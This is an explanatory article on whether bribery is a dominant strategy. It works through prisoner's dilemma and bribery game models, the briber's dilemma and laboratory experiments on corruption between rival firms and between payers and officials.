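# Is bribery a dominant strategy? The prisoner's dilemma, bribery games and laboratory evidence on corruption

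## What does it mean to treat bribery as a game?

Bribery is giving something of value to a decision-maker in the expectation that they will violate a duty in return. Economists and psychologists often study it with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. The people in such a model are its players, a player's plan of action is a strategy, and the number that measures how well a player does is a payoff. Only some bribes fit the familiar description of bribery as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a best choice whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody made that choice. Whether a bribe fits depends largely on who the players are.

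### Bribes, corruption and entitlement

The definition above is the general one in *Factors influencing the perception of transactions as gifts or bribes*, which reports an online experiment in which 521 US participants judged eight hypothetical scenarios. Participants were more likely to see a gift as a bribe if it was expensive, if it was money, or if the giver and recipient had a purely professional relationship. Some gifts are therefore hard to classify, but the cases that game theorists model are mostly clear examples of bribery.

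Corruption is a wider term than bribery. Bardhan (1997), in *Corruption and Development*, mostly uses it to mean the use of public office for private gain, which includes an official pocketing aid money without being offered a bribe. Köbis, Van Prooijen and colleagues (2016), in *Prospection in individual and interpersonal corruption dilemmas*, separate individual corruption, where a power holder acts alone, from interpersonal corruption, such as bribery, where the power holder needs a partner. Bardhan also warns against treating "corrupt", "illegal" and "immoral" as synonyms. Tipping the maître d' for a better table is a bribe of sorts but legal, and bribing a policeman not to torture a suspect is corrupt, though many people would not call it immoral.

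Bribes differ in whether the payer is entitled to what they buy. Basu (2011), in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe*, calls a payment a harassment bribe when an official extracts it for something the payer is already entitled to. Basu, then chief economic adviser at India's Ministry of Finance, had in mind taxpayers who must pay a bribe to receive their refund, or exporters who have completed every formality but must still pay to clear customs. A collusive bribe buys something the payer is not entitled to, and both payer and official gain from it, as when a driver with no valid licence pays an inspector to overlook the fact. Bardhan had heard that Russian has separate words for the two, *mzdoimstvo* for taking money to do what you should do anyway and *likhoimstvo* for taking money to do what you should not.

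The distinction matters because the two kinds of bribe push behaviour in opposite directions. Extortion puts a cost on good behaviour, while a bribe to escape the rules puts a cost on bad behaviour, as Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016) observe in *The microeconomics of corruption*. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) found a difference of this kind in the laboratory. Their participants could contribute to a common pot, and an official could punish them. Bribery damaged cooperation when the official was free to punish even generous contributors, and so could extract harassment bribes from them. It did not damage cooperation when the rules protected generous contributors, even though collusive bribery continued.

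Some payments are hard to classify. "Speed money" buys a faster decision on an application that would have succeeded anyway. The applicant is entitled to the permit, but not really to skip the queue. Bardhan cites the economist Gunnar Myrdal's argument that corrupt officials may create delays to attract such payments. If so, an applicant who sees the bribe as a shortcut is actually the victim of a harassment bribe.

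### Who is in the game

A typical bribe involves a payer, often a firm, and an official who makes the decision. It also affects the public, which bears the harm, and sometimes a rival who wants the same favour. In *An Experimental Bribery Game*, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) give the examples of a firm that wants a licence for a polluting activity and a firm that sells to the government at too high a price. The payer and the official gain in both cases, but the deal harms the local population in the first and taxpayers in the second. Economists call this harm a negative externality because it falls on people who took no part in the transaction.

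A two-player game can include only two of the four parties: the public, the official, the client and the client's rival. The first question about any model of bribery is therefore which parties it includes and how it treats the rest. Burguet and colleagues start their survey from a model with the public, its official and the official's client, but no rival. Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen (2016), in *Bribery*, had two contestants compete for a prize and let both of them bribe the referee, a design that includes the rival but not the wider public.

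The choice of players can change whether bribery looks harmful. Bardhan describes an argument that bribery for government contracts does no economic damage because the firm with the lowest costs can afford to pay the largest bribe. If the official sells the contract to the highest bidder, the most efficient firm wins, just as in an honest auction. That reasoning looks fairly good if the only players are the firms and the official, but worse if taxpayers are included, because the official keeps the money that an open auction would have brought into the treasury. Bardhan adds that the winner may also get away with supplying poor goods at the price of good ones.

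### The prisoner's dilemma

The game takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can secure only token sentences for firearms possession. The payoffs below, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, fit this story. Higher numbers are better outcomes, and Row's payoff comes first in each pair.

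| | Column stays silent | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column stays silent, Row gets 2 from silence and 3 from confessing. If Column confesses, Row gets 0 from silence and 1 from confessing. Row does better by confessing in both cases, so confessing is a dominant strategy, which is a choice that gives a player a better result than any alternative, whatever the others do. Column's payoffs mirror Row's, so confessing is dominant for Column too. Both confess and get 1 each, though they would each have got 2 if both had stayed silent.

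Game theorists write the general case with four letters. *T*, the temptation, is the payoff to a player who defects (here, confesses) while the other cooperates. *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation, *P* the punishment for mutual defection, and *S* the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone. A prisoner's dilemma is any game with

*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

In the table this is 3 > 2 > 1 > 0, though the size of the gaps doesn't matter. Dominance requires *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*, and the dilemma also requires *R* > *P*. A game can meet the first two conditions but not the third, in which case the players have an obvious best choice and no reason to regret it. Anyone who calls bribery a prisoner's dilemma is claiming both dominance and *R* > *P*, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

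Dominance is also a very strong property, because a player needs to know only their own payoffs to act on a dominant strategy. If paying bribes were dominant for a firm, its managers would not need to consider whether their competitors were honest.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, first studied the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950, when they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the prison story for an audience of Stanford psychologists. He usually gets credit for the name too, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared in print in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

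In a bribery game, it can be useful to treat a payer and an official together as one player. Abbink and colleagues built their experiment around nine such pairs. Each member of an honest pair earned 36 units in a round. If the payer transferred 6 units and the official returned the favour, each of them earned 48, and each person outside the pair lost 3. Suppose that *k* of the other eight pairs are corrupt. Each member of an honest pair then earns 36 − 3*k*, and each member of a corrupt pair earns 48 − 3*k*. Corruption therefore pays 12 units more, whatever the value of *k*. But if all nine pairs are corrupt, each person earns only 48 − 24 = 24, compared with 36 if all are honest. The game between pairs is therefore a prisoner's dilemma with many players. This analysis assumes that the payer and the official in a pair can rely on each other to go through with the deal.

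### Equilibrium, with and without empty threats

Many games have no dominant strategy, so game theorists usually analyze them using a weaker concept, the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium because if only one prisoner switched to silence, that prisoner's payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

The stag hunt is a better example because neither player has a dominant strategy. Two hunters can catch a deer together, worth 2 to each, or either can catch a hare alone, worth 1. A hunter who waits for the deer without the partner gets 0. Each hunter does best by choosing the same animal as the partner (2 against 1 for deer, 1 against 0 for hare), so both hunting deer and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. This is a coordination game, one with several equilibria, in which the best choice depends on what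 a player expects others to do. Burguet and colleagues review models of corruption with this structure, where the same society could settle into widespread honesty or widespread bribery. Even if bribery were common in such a society, it would not be a dominant strategy.

Bribes also tend to happen in turns, with an offer followed by an answer. Verbel (2024), in *Easier Together*, used one of the simplest games of this type. A citizen, an official and a third person start with 100 units each. The citizen may offer the official a bribe of 20. If the citizen makes no offer, or the official refuses it, everyone keeps 100. If the official accepts, the citizen gains 40 from the favour and pays the official 20, so both finish with 120 and the third person drops to 60.

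Solving such a game starts with the last move. An official who is offered a bribe gets 120 by accepting and 100 by refusing, so a self-interested official accepts. The citizen can work this out in advance and makes the offer, because it leads to 120 rather than the 100 from not offering.

The game also has another Nash equilibrium, in which the official intends to refuse any bribe and the citizen offers none. The citizen gains nothing by offering, because the official would refuse, and the official gains nothing by dropping the intention, because no offer is coming. Both stay honest, but only because the official's refusal is never tested. Refusing an actual offer would leave the official 20 units worse off. In a game played in turns, a Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it relies on no threat or promise that a player would not carry out, and only the corrupt outcome meets that condition.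 Reinhard Selten introduced the idea in 1965, according to Econlib, an online economics library. In *Award ceremony speech*, given when Selten shared the economics Nobel in 1994, Mäler said that excluding empty threats and promises had allowed stronger predictions.

Promises matter at least as much as threats in bribery. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so neither side can bind itself to keep its word. Verbel's game avoids this problem by treating accepting the bribe and granting the favour as a single act. A game in which the official can keep the money and do nothing has quite a different solution. Verbel's two decision-makers are not in a prisoner's dilemma, since both do better with the bribe than without it, at the expense of a third person who has no move.

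### Why researchers turned to the laboratory

In Verbel's game, the subgame-perfect prediction is that self-interested citizens always offer a bribe and self-interested officials always accept it. Verbel tested this with 174 students at the University of Nottingham, who played for money and decided for both roles before learning which they would have. Some 61% offered the bribe and 59% were willing to accept one, so about 40% in each role passed up the chance to earn more. In a second game, the official alone chose between the same two outcomes, 100 for everyone or 120, 120 and 60, which turned the bribe into embezzlement. Only 50% took the corrupt option. Verbel's explanation is that people find corruption easier when they share responsibility for it. Other explanations may be possible, but the difference cannot be due to the payoffs, which were identical in both games.

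This is hard to learn from real officials, because people who pay and take bribes have every reason to keep quiet. In 1997, Bardhan thought good data on the subject did not exist. Researchers have since found ways around the secrecy. Burguet and colleagues describe a study by Benjamin Olken and Patrick Barron, whose surveyors posed as truck drivers' assistants in the Indonesian province of Aceh and recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments on 304 trips. It is much cheaper to ask people how corrupt they think their surroundings are, but when Olken compared villagers' suspicions about a road project with the money missing from it, the two were only weakly related. Even a perfect count of bribes would not show what causes them, because places with harsher penalties also differ in wages, courts, habits and much else, and nobody can hold all of that constant while changing the penalty.

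In a laboratory, a researcher can change one feature of a bribery game at a time. Abbink and colleagues, who knew of no earlier bribery game in the economic literature, ran three versions of theirs at the University of Bonn in November 1998. In the first, a payer could send money to an official and the official could return the favour, with no harm to anyone else. The second added a loss of 3 units for every participant outside the pair. The third kept that loss and added a 0.3% chance, each time an official accepted a transfer, that both players would forfeit all their earnings and leave the experiment. If behaviour differed between one version and the next, the added feature was the likely cause. The researchers did not tell participants that the experiment was about bribery. The screens showed only "player 1" and "player 2" and never used the word "bribe". A quarter of a century later,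 Verbel told students explicitly that they were bribing an official.

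## When is bribing a dominant strategy for competing firms?

Two firms that want the same government contract are good candidates for a prisoner's dilemma, because they face the same choice and one firm's win is the other's loss. Suppose the contract is worth *V* to the winner after the cost of doing the work. The official who awards it takes bribes of a fixed size, *b*, which a firm pays whether or not it wins. A firm that bribes also faces an expected penalty, *c*, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If only one firm bribes, it wins. If both bribe, or neither does, each has an even chance of winning.

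If the rival is honest, bribing raises a firm's chance of winning from one half to certainty. If the rival bribes, it raises the chance from zero to one half. The improvement is worth *V*/2 in both cases and costs *b* + *c*, so bribing is a dominant strategy exactly when

*b* + *c* < *V*/2.

Take a contract worth 100, a bribe of 20 and no penalty. Firm A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B stays honest | B bribes |
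|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **A bribes** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

Bribing earns Firm A 80 rather than 50 if Firm B is honest, and 30 rather than 0 if Firm B bribes. The same is true for Firm B, so both bribe and expect 30 each. Together they pay the official 40, but each has the same even chance of winning as if neither had bribed.

An expected penalty of 35, such as a 10% chance of a fine of 350, makes honesty dominant. A lone briber now expects 45, and two bribers expect −5 each. A firm therefore does better by staying honest whether its rival is honest (50 instead of 45) or bribes (0 instead of −5). The penalty has this effect even though a lone briber still expects to profit.

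Jandhyala and Oliveira (2021), in *The Role of International Anti-Corruption Regulations in Promoting Socially Responsible Practices*, note that firms worry about losing business to rivals who bribe. In the game above, that worry should not affect whether a firm bribes. With no penalty, bribing earns a firm an extra 30 whatever its rival does, so it would bribe even if it knew its rival was honest. Managers who would stop bribing if they could trust their competitors face different payoffs from the ones in this game.

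### Crowds and favourites

The threshold of *V*/2 applies only to two evenly matched firms. Suppose *N* firms compete and the official picks at random among those that bribed. A briber does worst when every other firm has bribed too, because the bribe then buys only a 1-in-*N* chance of winning. Bribing is therefore dominant only if *b* + *c* is below *V*/*N*.

With a contract worth 100, a bribe of 20 and no penalty, bribing is dominant for up to four firms. It isn't dominant with ten, because a firm whose nine rivals have all bribed would pay 20 for a 10% chance of 100 and would do better not to bribe. In that market, bribing is profitable if at most three rivals do it, breaks even at four and loses money beyond that. Jandhyala and Oliveira's model has a similar effect, in which competition among bribers can reduce what each gets from bribing. Firms in their model choose the share of projects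 on which to bribe, and may bribe on some but not all.

Uneven odds can also stop bribing from being a dominant strategy. Suppose an honest official would give the contract to A with probability 80% and to B with probability 20%, and that the same odds apply if both firms bribe. The contract is worth 100, the bribe is 30 and there is no penalty.

| | B stays honest | B bribes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays honest** | 80, 20 | 0, 70 |
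| **A bribes** | 70, 0 | 50, −10 |

Firm A, the favourite, does better by bribing only if B bribes, when it earns 50 instead of 0. If B is honest, bribing leaves A 10 worse off. B does better by bribing only if A doesn't. Neither firm has a dominant strategy, and in every cell of the payoff table one of them would gain by switching. A total cost of 30 would be well below the threshold for two equal firms, but here bribing is dominant for both only if the cost is below 20, the value of the weaker firm's chance of winning honestly.

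### What Macrae proved

The usual source for the claim that bribing is dominant is J. Macrae's 1982 article, *Underdevelopment and the Economics of Corruption*. Jandhyala and Oliveira cite it as proof that bribing is the dominant strategy "under certain conditions", which are quite demanding.

In Macrae's model, the official can improve a firm's chance of winning but not guarantee it. Suppose four firms compete for a contract worth 100 units, and each has a 25% chance if none bribes. If the official can shift a firm's chance by 15 percentage points, a lone briber's chance rises to 40% and a lone honest firm's falls to 10%. If all four bribe, each is back at 25%. Bribing therefore adds 15 points, or 15 units of expected value, whether none or all of a firm's rivals bribe, which makes it possible for bribing to be a dominant strategy.

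In Macrae's model, the official retaliates against firms that don't pay by causing delays and other difficulties. Macrae assumed that these cost a firm as much as the bribe, so if the bribe is 20, a firm loses 20 whether it pays or not. Bribing is then dominant as long as the expected penalty is below 15. Without the retaliation, a firm that bribed would be 5 units worse off than if it hadn't, even if there were no penalty. The result therefore depends on an official who is already corrupt and makes it costly not to bribe.

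Macrae also assumed that a firm that refuses to bribe always keeps some chance of winning. This limits the official's influence, since a bribe can't raise a firm's chances by more than refusing would lower them. The limit is 25 percentage points with four firms and 5 with twenty. Among twenty firms, an expected penalty worth 5% of the contract would be enough to keep bribery from being dominant.

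Whether bribing is dominant also depends on the risk of detection. Macrae let the chance of punishment differ between a firm that bribes alone and one that bribes along with everyone else. Suppose the expected penalty is 20 for a lone briber, whose honest rivals may complain, but only 5 when all four firms bribe. The gain of 15 then justifies bribing when the other firms all bribe, but not when they are all honest. Bribing is therefore no longer dominant, and the firms are in a coordination game of the kind that writers on corruption often call an assurance game.

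The effect of certifying firms as honest depends on which game they are playing. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption is not mainly an assurance problem* (2019) describes proposals for such certification by professors Philip Nichols and Avinash Dixit. In an assurance game, certification could move firms from the corrupt equilibrium to the honest one without any material sanction, because a firm that believes its rivals are honest wants to be honest too. In the two-firm game with payoffs of 80 and 50, a firm would learn from its rival's certificate only that its own bribe was sure to work. According to the blog, Dixit is fairly agnostic about which game is closer to systemic corruption. The algebra can't settle that, because a change in the detection rate is enough to turn one game into the other.

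### When the largest bribe wins

So far the official has charged a fixed price of 20. The official could instead ask the firms for offers, and they would then have to decide how much to pay as well as whether to pay.

Two equal firms again compete for a contract worth 100, with no penalty for bribing. The firm that offers the larger bribe wins, and only the winner pays. If B offers 20, A's best reply is to offer a little over 20 and keep almost 80. If B offers 60, A's best reply is a little over 60. If B offers 100, A can't gain anything by winning. The best offer depends on the rival's offer, so no offer is dominant. Each firm has a reason to outbid the other until both offer 100, which is the Nash equilibrium and leaves both with nothing. They would have had 50 each if neither had bribed, and 30 each if both had bribed at the fixed price.

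If losers pay nothing, a token bribe never does worse than offering nothing, and it wins the contract if the rival has offered nothing. But it does no better than offering nothing against a rival who offers more, so it isn't dominant in the stronger sense used here.

If the official keeps the losing bribes, no pair of fixed offers is an equilibrium, because one firm can always do better by raising, cutting or withdrawing its bribe. In equilibrium, the firms must randomize their offers. Suppose the contract is worth 100 and B picks an offer at random between 0 and 100. If A offers 40, it wins 40% of the time, which is worth 40 on average, but it pays 40 whether it wins or loses. A's expected profit is likewise zero for any other offer up to 100, including no bribe at all.

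Real firms usually know their own costs better than their rivals'. Lien (1986), in *A Note on Competitive Bribery Games*, analyzed this case for *n* firms competing for a contract at a fixed price. Each firm knows its own gross profit from the contract, *z*, but knows only how likely different profits are for its rivals. If *F*(*t*) is the chance that a given rival's profit is below *t*, and the official refunds losing bribes, the equilibrium bribe is

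*B*(*z*) = *z* − [∫ *F*(*t*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*t*] / *F*(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible profit up to *z*. The last term is the part of the profit that the firm keeps if it wins. Suppose there are two firms and every profit between 20 and 100 is equally likely. The formula then puts each firm's bribe halfway between 20 and its own profit, so a firm with a profit of 60 offers 40. With ten firms, it offers 56.

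Each firm's bribe is a best reply only if its rival follows the same strategy. If the rival halved all its offers, they would run from 10 to 30, and the firm with a profit of 60 would do best to cut its own offer from 40 to 30, which would always win. Lien also solved the version in which losers forfeit their bribes, and he classified Macrae's model as this type. In that version, the same firm offers only 20. It pays 20 on average under either rule, because it has an even chance of losing and pays its offer of 40 in the first version only when it wins.

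Lien was mainly concerned with the efficiency argument that Bardhan later reviewed, in which the lowest-cost producer wins by paying the largest bribe. Paul Beck and Michael Maher had already shown that this holds for equilibria in which all firms follow the same bribing rule. Lien proved that these are the only equilibria if the firms' profits come from the same distribution. Because the result is about a Nash equilibrium, it does not support the claim that bribery is dominant.

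### The briber's dilemma

The most general one-shot version of the problem is in Kingston's *Social Structure and Cultures of Corruption* (2005). An official has a favour worth *R* to give to one of *N* clients, who might be firms, villages or individuals. The official first announces how bribes will affect each client's chances. The clients then choose their bribes, and the official awards the favour by the announced rule. The official risks a fine if that rule is not the impartial one, but the clients face no penalty.

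If the official's expected fine is larger than *R*, the official announces the impartial rule. Bribes then have no effect, so paying nothing is a dominant strategy for every client. If the expected fine is smaller than *R*, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is corrupt and every client's expected gain is zero. Suppose the favour is worth 100 and the fine is 400. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected fine is 80 and the official collects 100 in bribes, for an expected net gain of 20. With a 30% chance, the expected fine is 120 and the official stays honest.

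The clients end up with nothing because the official moves first and can choose a rule that extracts the full value of the favour. A rule that brought in less could not be part of an equilibrium, because the official would switch to a more lucrative one. Selling to the highest bidder extracts the full value, since at least two clients then bid *R*. Kingston also gives a form of weighted lottery in which, with two clients, each one's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its bribe. For a favour worth 100, both clients pay 50 in equilibrium for an even chance of winning, so their expected gain is zero. The best bribe again depends on what the other client pays. It is about 36 if the other pays 20, and 50 if the other pays 50.

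Kingston calls this situation the "briber's dilemma", a term from a 1999 book by Donatella della Porta and Alberto Vannucci. It is a prisoner's dilemma among rivals for a favour, in which each gains by bribing but all would gain if none could. The fixed-price game with payoffs of 80, 50, 30 and 0 is an exact example. Kingston's own game fits less closely because, although the clients lose collectively from bribery, no bribe is dominant, and a client whose rival has bid the full value of the favour gains nothing by bidding too.

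The loss is also uneven. Kingston's clients would be better off on average without bribery, but each gives up the value of its chance under the impartial rule. If two clients have 90% and 10% chances under that rule of winning a favour worth 100, bribery costs them 90 and 10 respectively. A client with no chance under the rule has nothing to lose from bribery and no reason to join a pact against it. Such a pact would be hard to enforce in a single round anyway, though Kingston shows that clients who deal with each other repeatedly may manage it.

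Bribes are usually far smaller than they would be if competition drove them up to the full value of the favour. Bardhan finds this astonishing, and it is known as the Tullock paradox, after the economist Gordon Tullock. In one of Tullock's examples, the New York congressman Mario Biaggi used his influence to save a huge Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000. Barriers to entry may explain the paradox, because an official with only one potential briber can't hold an auction. If so, the fixed-price game may be closer to many real cases than the bidding models are, and the bribe will often cost far less than the threshold for dominance.

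Public procurement may be different. Jandhyala and Oliveira cite an OECD estimate that bribes there range from 5% to 25% of the contract's value. That value is the contract's price, whereas *V* in the two-firm game is the profit. For a firm with a 10% profit margin, a bribe of 5% of the price is half the profit, the point at which bribing stops being dominant for two equal firms. A bribe of 25% would be two and a half times the profit, and no firm would pay it unless it could recover the money somewhere.

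Firms can often recover the cost of a bribe, which is the main weakness of the briber's dilemma as a description of public contracts. Abramo's *A short note on the prisoner’s dilemma as applied to public procurement* argues that the prisoner's dilemma is a poor metaphor for public tenders and that it is arbitrary to assume bribery costs the participants money. Suppose that in the two-firm game with a bribe of 20 and no penalty, the bribed official also lets the winner charge the government an extra 60. A lone briber now gets 140. If both firms bribe, each has an even chance of 160 and pays 20, so each expects 60, compared with 50 if both are honest. Bribing is still dominant, but there is no dilemma, because the firms are better off when both bribe. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, seems to have bought a similar advantage. Jandhyala and Oliveira report that it paid $788 million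 in bribes for 100 projects in 12 countries between 2001 and 2016, and that the bribes both won it the work and protected it from the consequences of poor performance. Competing firms that can pass the cost of bribes on to taxpayers would have little interest in a pact against bribery.

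## Is bribing also the best choice between the payer and the official?

Models of firms competing for a contract, including those of Macrae, Lien and Kingston, usually assume that an official who takes a bribe will do what the firm paid for. But no court would make the official deliver. Hwang and Lim, in *Corruption in Arbitration*, discuss a firm that hires an intermediary to obtain a benefit corruptly. Under the usual legal principles, the intermediary can't sue for an unpaid commission and the firm can't sue to recover money it has already paid.

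Graf Lambsdorff (2009), in *Making corrupt deals*, opens with a 1985 *Hindustan Times* horoscope that advised Virgos: "If paying a bribe to anyone, see that the job is done." This is hard to ensure because the payment and the favour rarely happen at the same moment, as Graf Lambsdorff and Teksoz (2002) point out in *Corrupt Relational Contracting*. Whoever delivers first risks getting nothing in return.

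Sometimes that is the official. One of Graf Lambsdorff and Teksoz's cases concerns a bank director in Potsdam who, in 1992, wanted a building site that the city owned. The director's friend and tennis partner was in charge of construction at the city office. The bank got its building permit before the normal procedures were complete, and the city sold the site to the bank rather than to a competitor. In return, the bank gave the official an option to buy a mansion well below the market price, but its senior management later declared the option void. Years afterwards, two friends of the official accused the director of demanding bribes for loans, and the director retaliated by revealing the deal over the site.

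### The corrupt deal as cooperation

The game that Abbink and colleagues ran in Bonn allows this kind of cheating. The payer can send the official up to 9 units and pays a fee of 2 to make the offer. The official receives three times the amount sent, because the researchers assumed that a given sum is worth more to a public servant than to a firm. The favour is worth 20 to the payer and costs the official 6, which represents the effort of justifying the decision to superiors. If the payer sends 6, the payoffs are as follows, with the payer's first.

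| | Official grants the favour | Official does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Payer sends 6** | 48, 48 | 28, 54 |
| **Payer sends nothing** | 56, 30 | 36, 36 |

If the payer and the official choose at the same time, the payer gets 8 more by not paying, whether the official grants the favour (56 instead of 48) or not (36 instead of 28). The official gets 6 more by not granting it, whether the payer pays (54 instead of 48) or not (36 instead of 30). Honesty is therefore the dominant strategy for both players.

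This is also a prisoner's dilemma, since the players earn 36 each when they could have had 48 each. But the payer and the official cooperate by going through with the bribe and are tempted to cheat, whereas rival firms cooperate by staying honest and are tempted to bribe. Bribery could be called a prisoner's dilemma in both games, but bribing is the dominant strategy only in the one between rivals.

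Cooperation between the payer and the official hurts everyone else, so the public is better off if the two can't trust each other. In the versions of the experiment that include harm to others, a completed deal costs the other participants twice what the pair gains.

### When the payer moves first

In the actual experiment, the players took turns. The payer chose a transfer, the official accepted or rejected it, and the official then decided whether to grant the favour. By then the official already has the money, so granting the favour costs 6 and brings nothing more in that round. An official who has accepted 1 unit chooses between 39 without the favour and 33 with it, and one who has accepted 9 chooses between 63 and 57. Paying more therefore doesn't make a self-interested official more likely to grant the favour. Without the favour, even the smallest transfer leaves the payer with 33 instead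 of 36, so a payer who expects this sends nothing.

But not paying is no longer a dominant strategy. If the official grants favours only to people who pay, the payer earns 48 by sending 6 and 36 by sending nothing. The payer holds back only because a self-interested official would keep the money without granting the favour.

Ortmann's *Understanding Corruption and Corruptibility Through Experiments* models corruption as a trust game. If the payer doesn't trust the official, there is no deal and both get 0. If the payer does, each gets 1 when the official keeps the promise, but when the official breaks it, the official gets 2 and the payer loses 1. The Bonn payoffs have the same pattern when measured from the honest outcome of 36 each. A completed deal gives each player an extra 12, while cheating gives the official an extra 18 and leaves the payer 8 worse off. In both games, the payer's best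 choice is to trust the official only if the official will keep the promise.

Economists had mostly used such games to model legal dealings, such as those between employers and employees, in which trust is usually welcome. In an earlier paper of the same title, Dušek, Ortmann and Lízal (2004) describe corruption as the same kind of game, except that it harms a third party.

Abbink and colleagues proved that no bribes or favours occur in any Nash equilibrium of the Bonn game, subgame-perfect or not. Ruling out the corrupt outcome therefore doesn't require an argument about empty threats, which was the only way to rule out the honest equilibrium in Verbel's game. In a single round, a payer who sends nothing is sure of at least 36. A payer who sends money and gets no favour ends up with at most 34, and gets that much only if the official rejects the transfer.

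The payer might threaten to report an official who cheats. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, modelled this threat in a one-off deal. An entrepreneur pays a bribe, the official decides whether to perform the illegal act, and the entrepreneur can then give the authorities evidence of the deal. Under ordinary penalties, an entrepreneur who reported the official would face the full sanction as well as losing the bribe. The official knows this and would keep the bribe without performing the act, so the entrepreneur doesn't pay. Buccirossi and Spagnolo conclude that self-interested people can't carry out such one-off deals unless the law is lenient enough to those who report themselves to make the threat credible.

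Changing the order of moves doesn't help either. If the official in the Bonn game had to grant the favour first, the payer could then save 8 by not paying, so an official who foresaw this would refuse to grant it.

In *Corrupt reciprocity*, Graf Lambsdorff and Frank studied a game in which the official could deliver a contract, keep the money without delivering, or blow the whistle. In the Nash equilibrium, the official keeps the money and nobody reports anything. Some payers nevertheless spent resources to punish officials who failed to deliver. An official who expects this may do better by delivering, so payers' willingness to take revenge can sustain a corrupt deal.

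Jacquemet (2005), in *Corruption as Betrayal*, adds the official's employer to the game. The official receives a wage from the employer and perhaps a bribe from someone with opposing interests, then chooses whether to serve one of them, which takes effort, or do nothing. Since the official keeps the wage and any bribe regardless, a self-interested official does nothing. The unique subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore has neither bribes nor honest work. Many officials do work honestly when nobody can check on them, which is a reason to be cautious about the prediction that they will always cheat a briber.

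### Thirty rounds, or no fixed end

Each pair in Bonn played 30 rounds and knew the number in advance. Completing the deal with a transfer of 6 in every round would have earned each player 1,440 units instead of 1,080, before any losses caused by other pairs. That gain seems a good reason to build trust, and participants did bribe far more than the theory predicts.

Theory still predicts that nobody bribes. In round 30, the official has no future payments to protect and would keep the money, so the payer sends nothing. Both players can work this out in round 29, so good behaviour in that round can't earn the official a later payment. The official would therefore cheat in round 29 too, and the payer again sends nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

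This argument depends on a known final round. If the pair may always meet again, the payer can send 6 each time but stop for good if the official ever fails to deliver. Cheating then gains the official 6 in that round (54 instead of 48) but loses him or her 12 in every later round (36 instead of 48).

To compare the two, economists use a discount factor, δ, which is how much a unit in the next round is worth now. It is lower if the official is impatient or unlikely to meet the payer again. The official does at least as well by keeping to the deal if

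6 ≤ 12(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 12δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 1/3. For an official who is perfectly patient, a one-in-three chance of another round each time is enough. The relationship would then last only half a round longer on average, but half of 12 is already 6.

The payer has no similar temptation, because an official who sees that no money has arrived won't grant the favour. If the two moved at the same time, the payer could gain 8 by secretly withholding the transfer, and δ would have to be at least 0.4 for the deal to hold.

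Larger bribes make the official more reliable in an open-ended relationship, because the official has more to lose by ending it. With a transfer of *t*, the official still gains 6 from cheating but loses 3*t* − 6 in each later round, so the deal holds only if δ is at least 2/*t*. That threshold is 2/3 for a transfer of 3 and 2/9 for a transfer of 9.

Ortmann likewise expects indefinite repetition to make corrupt deals possible at any reasonable discount factor. Honesty is still an equilibrium, though, because the payer does best never to pay an official who plans to cheat every time, and the official does best never to grant a favour to a payer who never pays. The pair are in a coordination game, and neither player has a dominant strategy.

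The calculation also assumes that the payer can recognize cheating. Officials sometimes fail to deliver because they can't. Graf Lambsdorff and Teksoz repeat Bardhan's story of a senior official in New Delhi who could stop a file immediately but wasn't sure of being able to speed one up. When several people can block a decision, a payer may not know whether the official cheated or was overruled. Ending the relationship after every failure would destroy some deals worth keeping, but forgiving failures would encourage officials to invent excuses.

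Payers and officials have other ways to protect themselves. Graf Lambsdorff and Teksoz distinguish repetition, which concerns future profits with the same partner, from reputation, which concerns future profits with other clients. An official who sells favours to many firms could lose business from all of them by cheating one, so a reputation for keeping promises is valuable. Some officials also ask for part of the bribe in advance. This limits what they can lose to a dishonest payer, but the official could keep the advance and do nothing. Buccirossi and Spagnolo note that in some countries the Mafia offers to enforce illegal deals for a fee.

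### When accepting the bribe delivers the favour

Many small bribes offer little opportunity to cheat. A hospital patient who pays a nurse to change the bed linen immediately will soon know whether the nurse has done it. Barr and Serra (2008) give this example in *The effects of externalities and framing on bribery* and argue that ordinary citizens often pay and receive the service at about the same time. In their game, an official who accepts a bribe automatically provides the service.

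A citizen and an official start with 35 units each. Offering a bribe costs the citizen 1, whether or not the official accepts, and the service is worth 16. Accepting costs the official 5, which covers the work, the effort of hiding it and the risk of punishment. A self-interested official will therefore accept any bribe above 5. Bribes come in whole units, so the citizen can offer 6, which leaves the citizen with 44 and the official with 36. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the bribe just covers the official's cost and the citizen gets almost all of the gain.

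Offering that bribe isn't a dominant strategy, because the citizen's best choice depends on how the official will respond. If the official rejects every bribe, the citizen loses 1 by making an offer. If the official accepts only bribes of 10 or more, the citizen does best to offer 10. Some people refuse bribes that would make them richer, so the citizen can't assume the official will accept.

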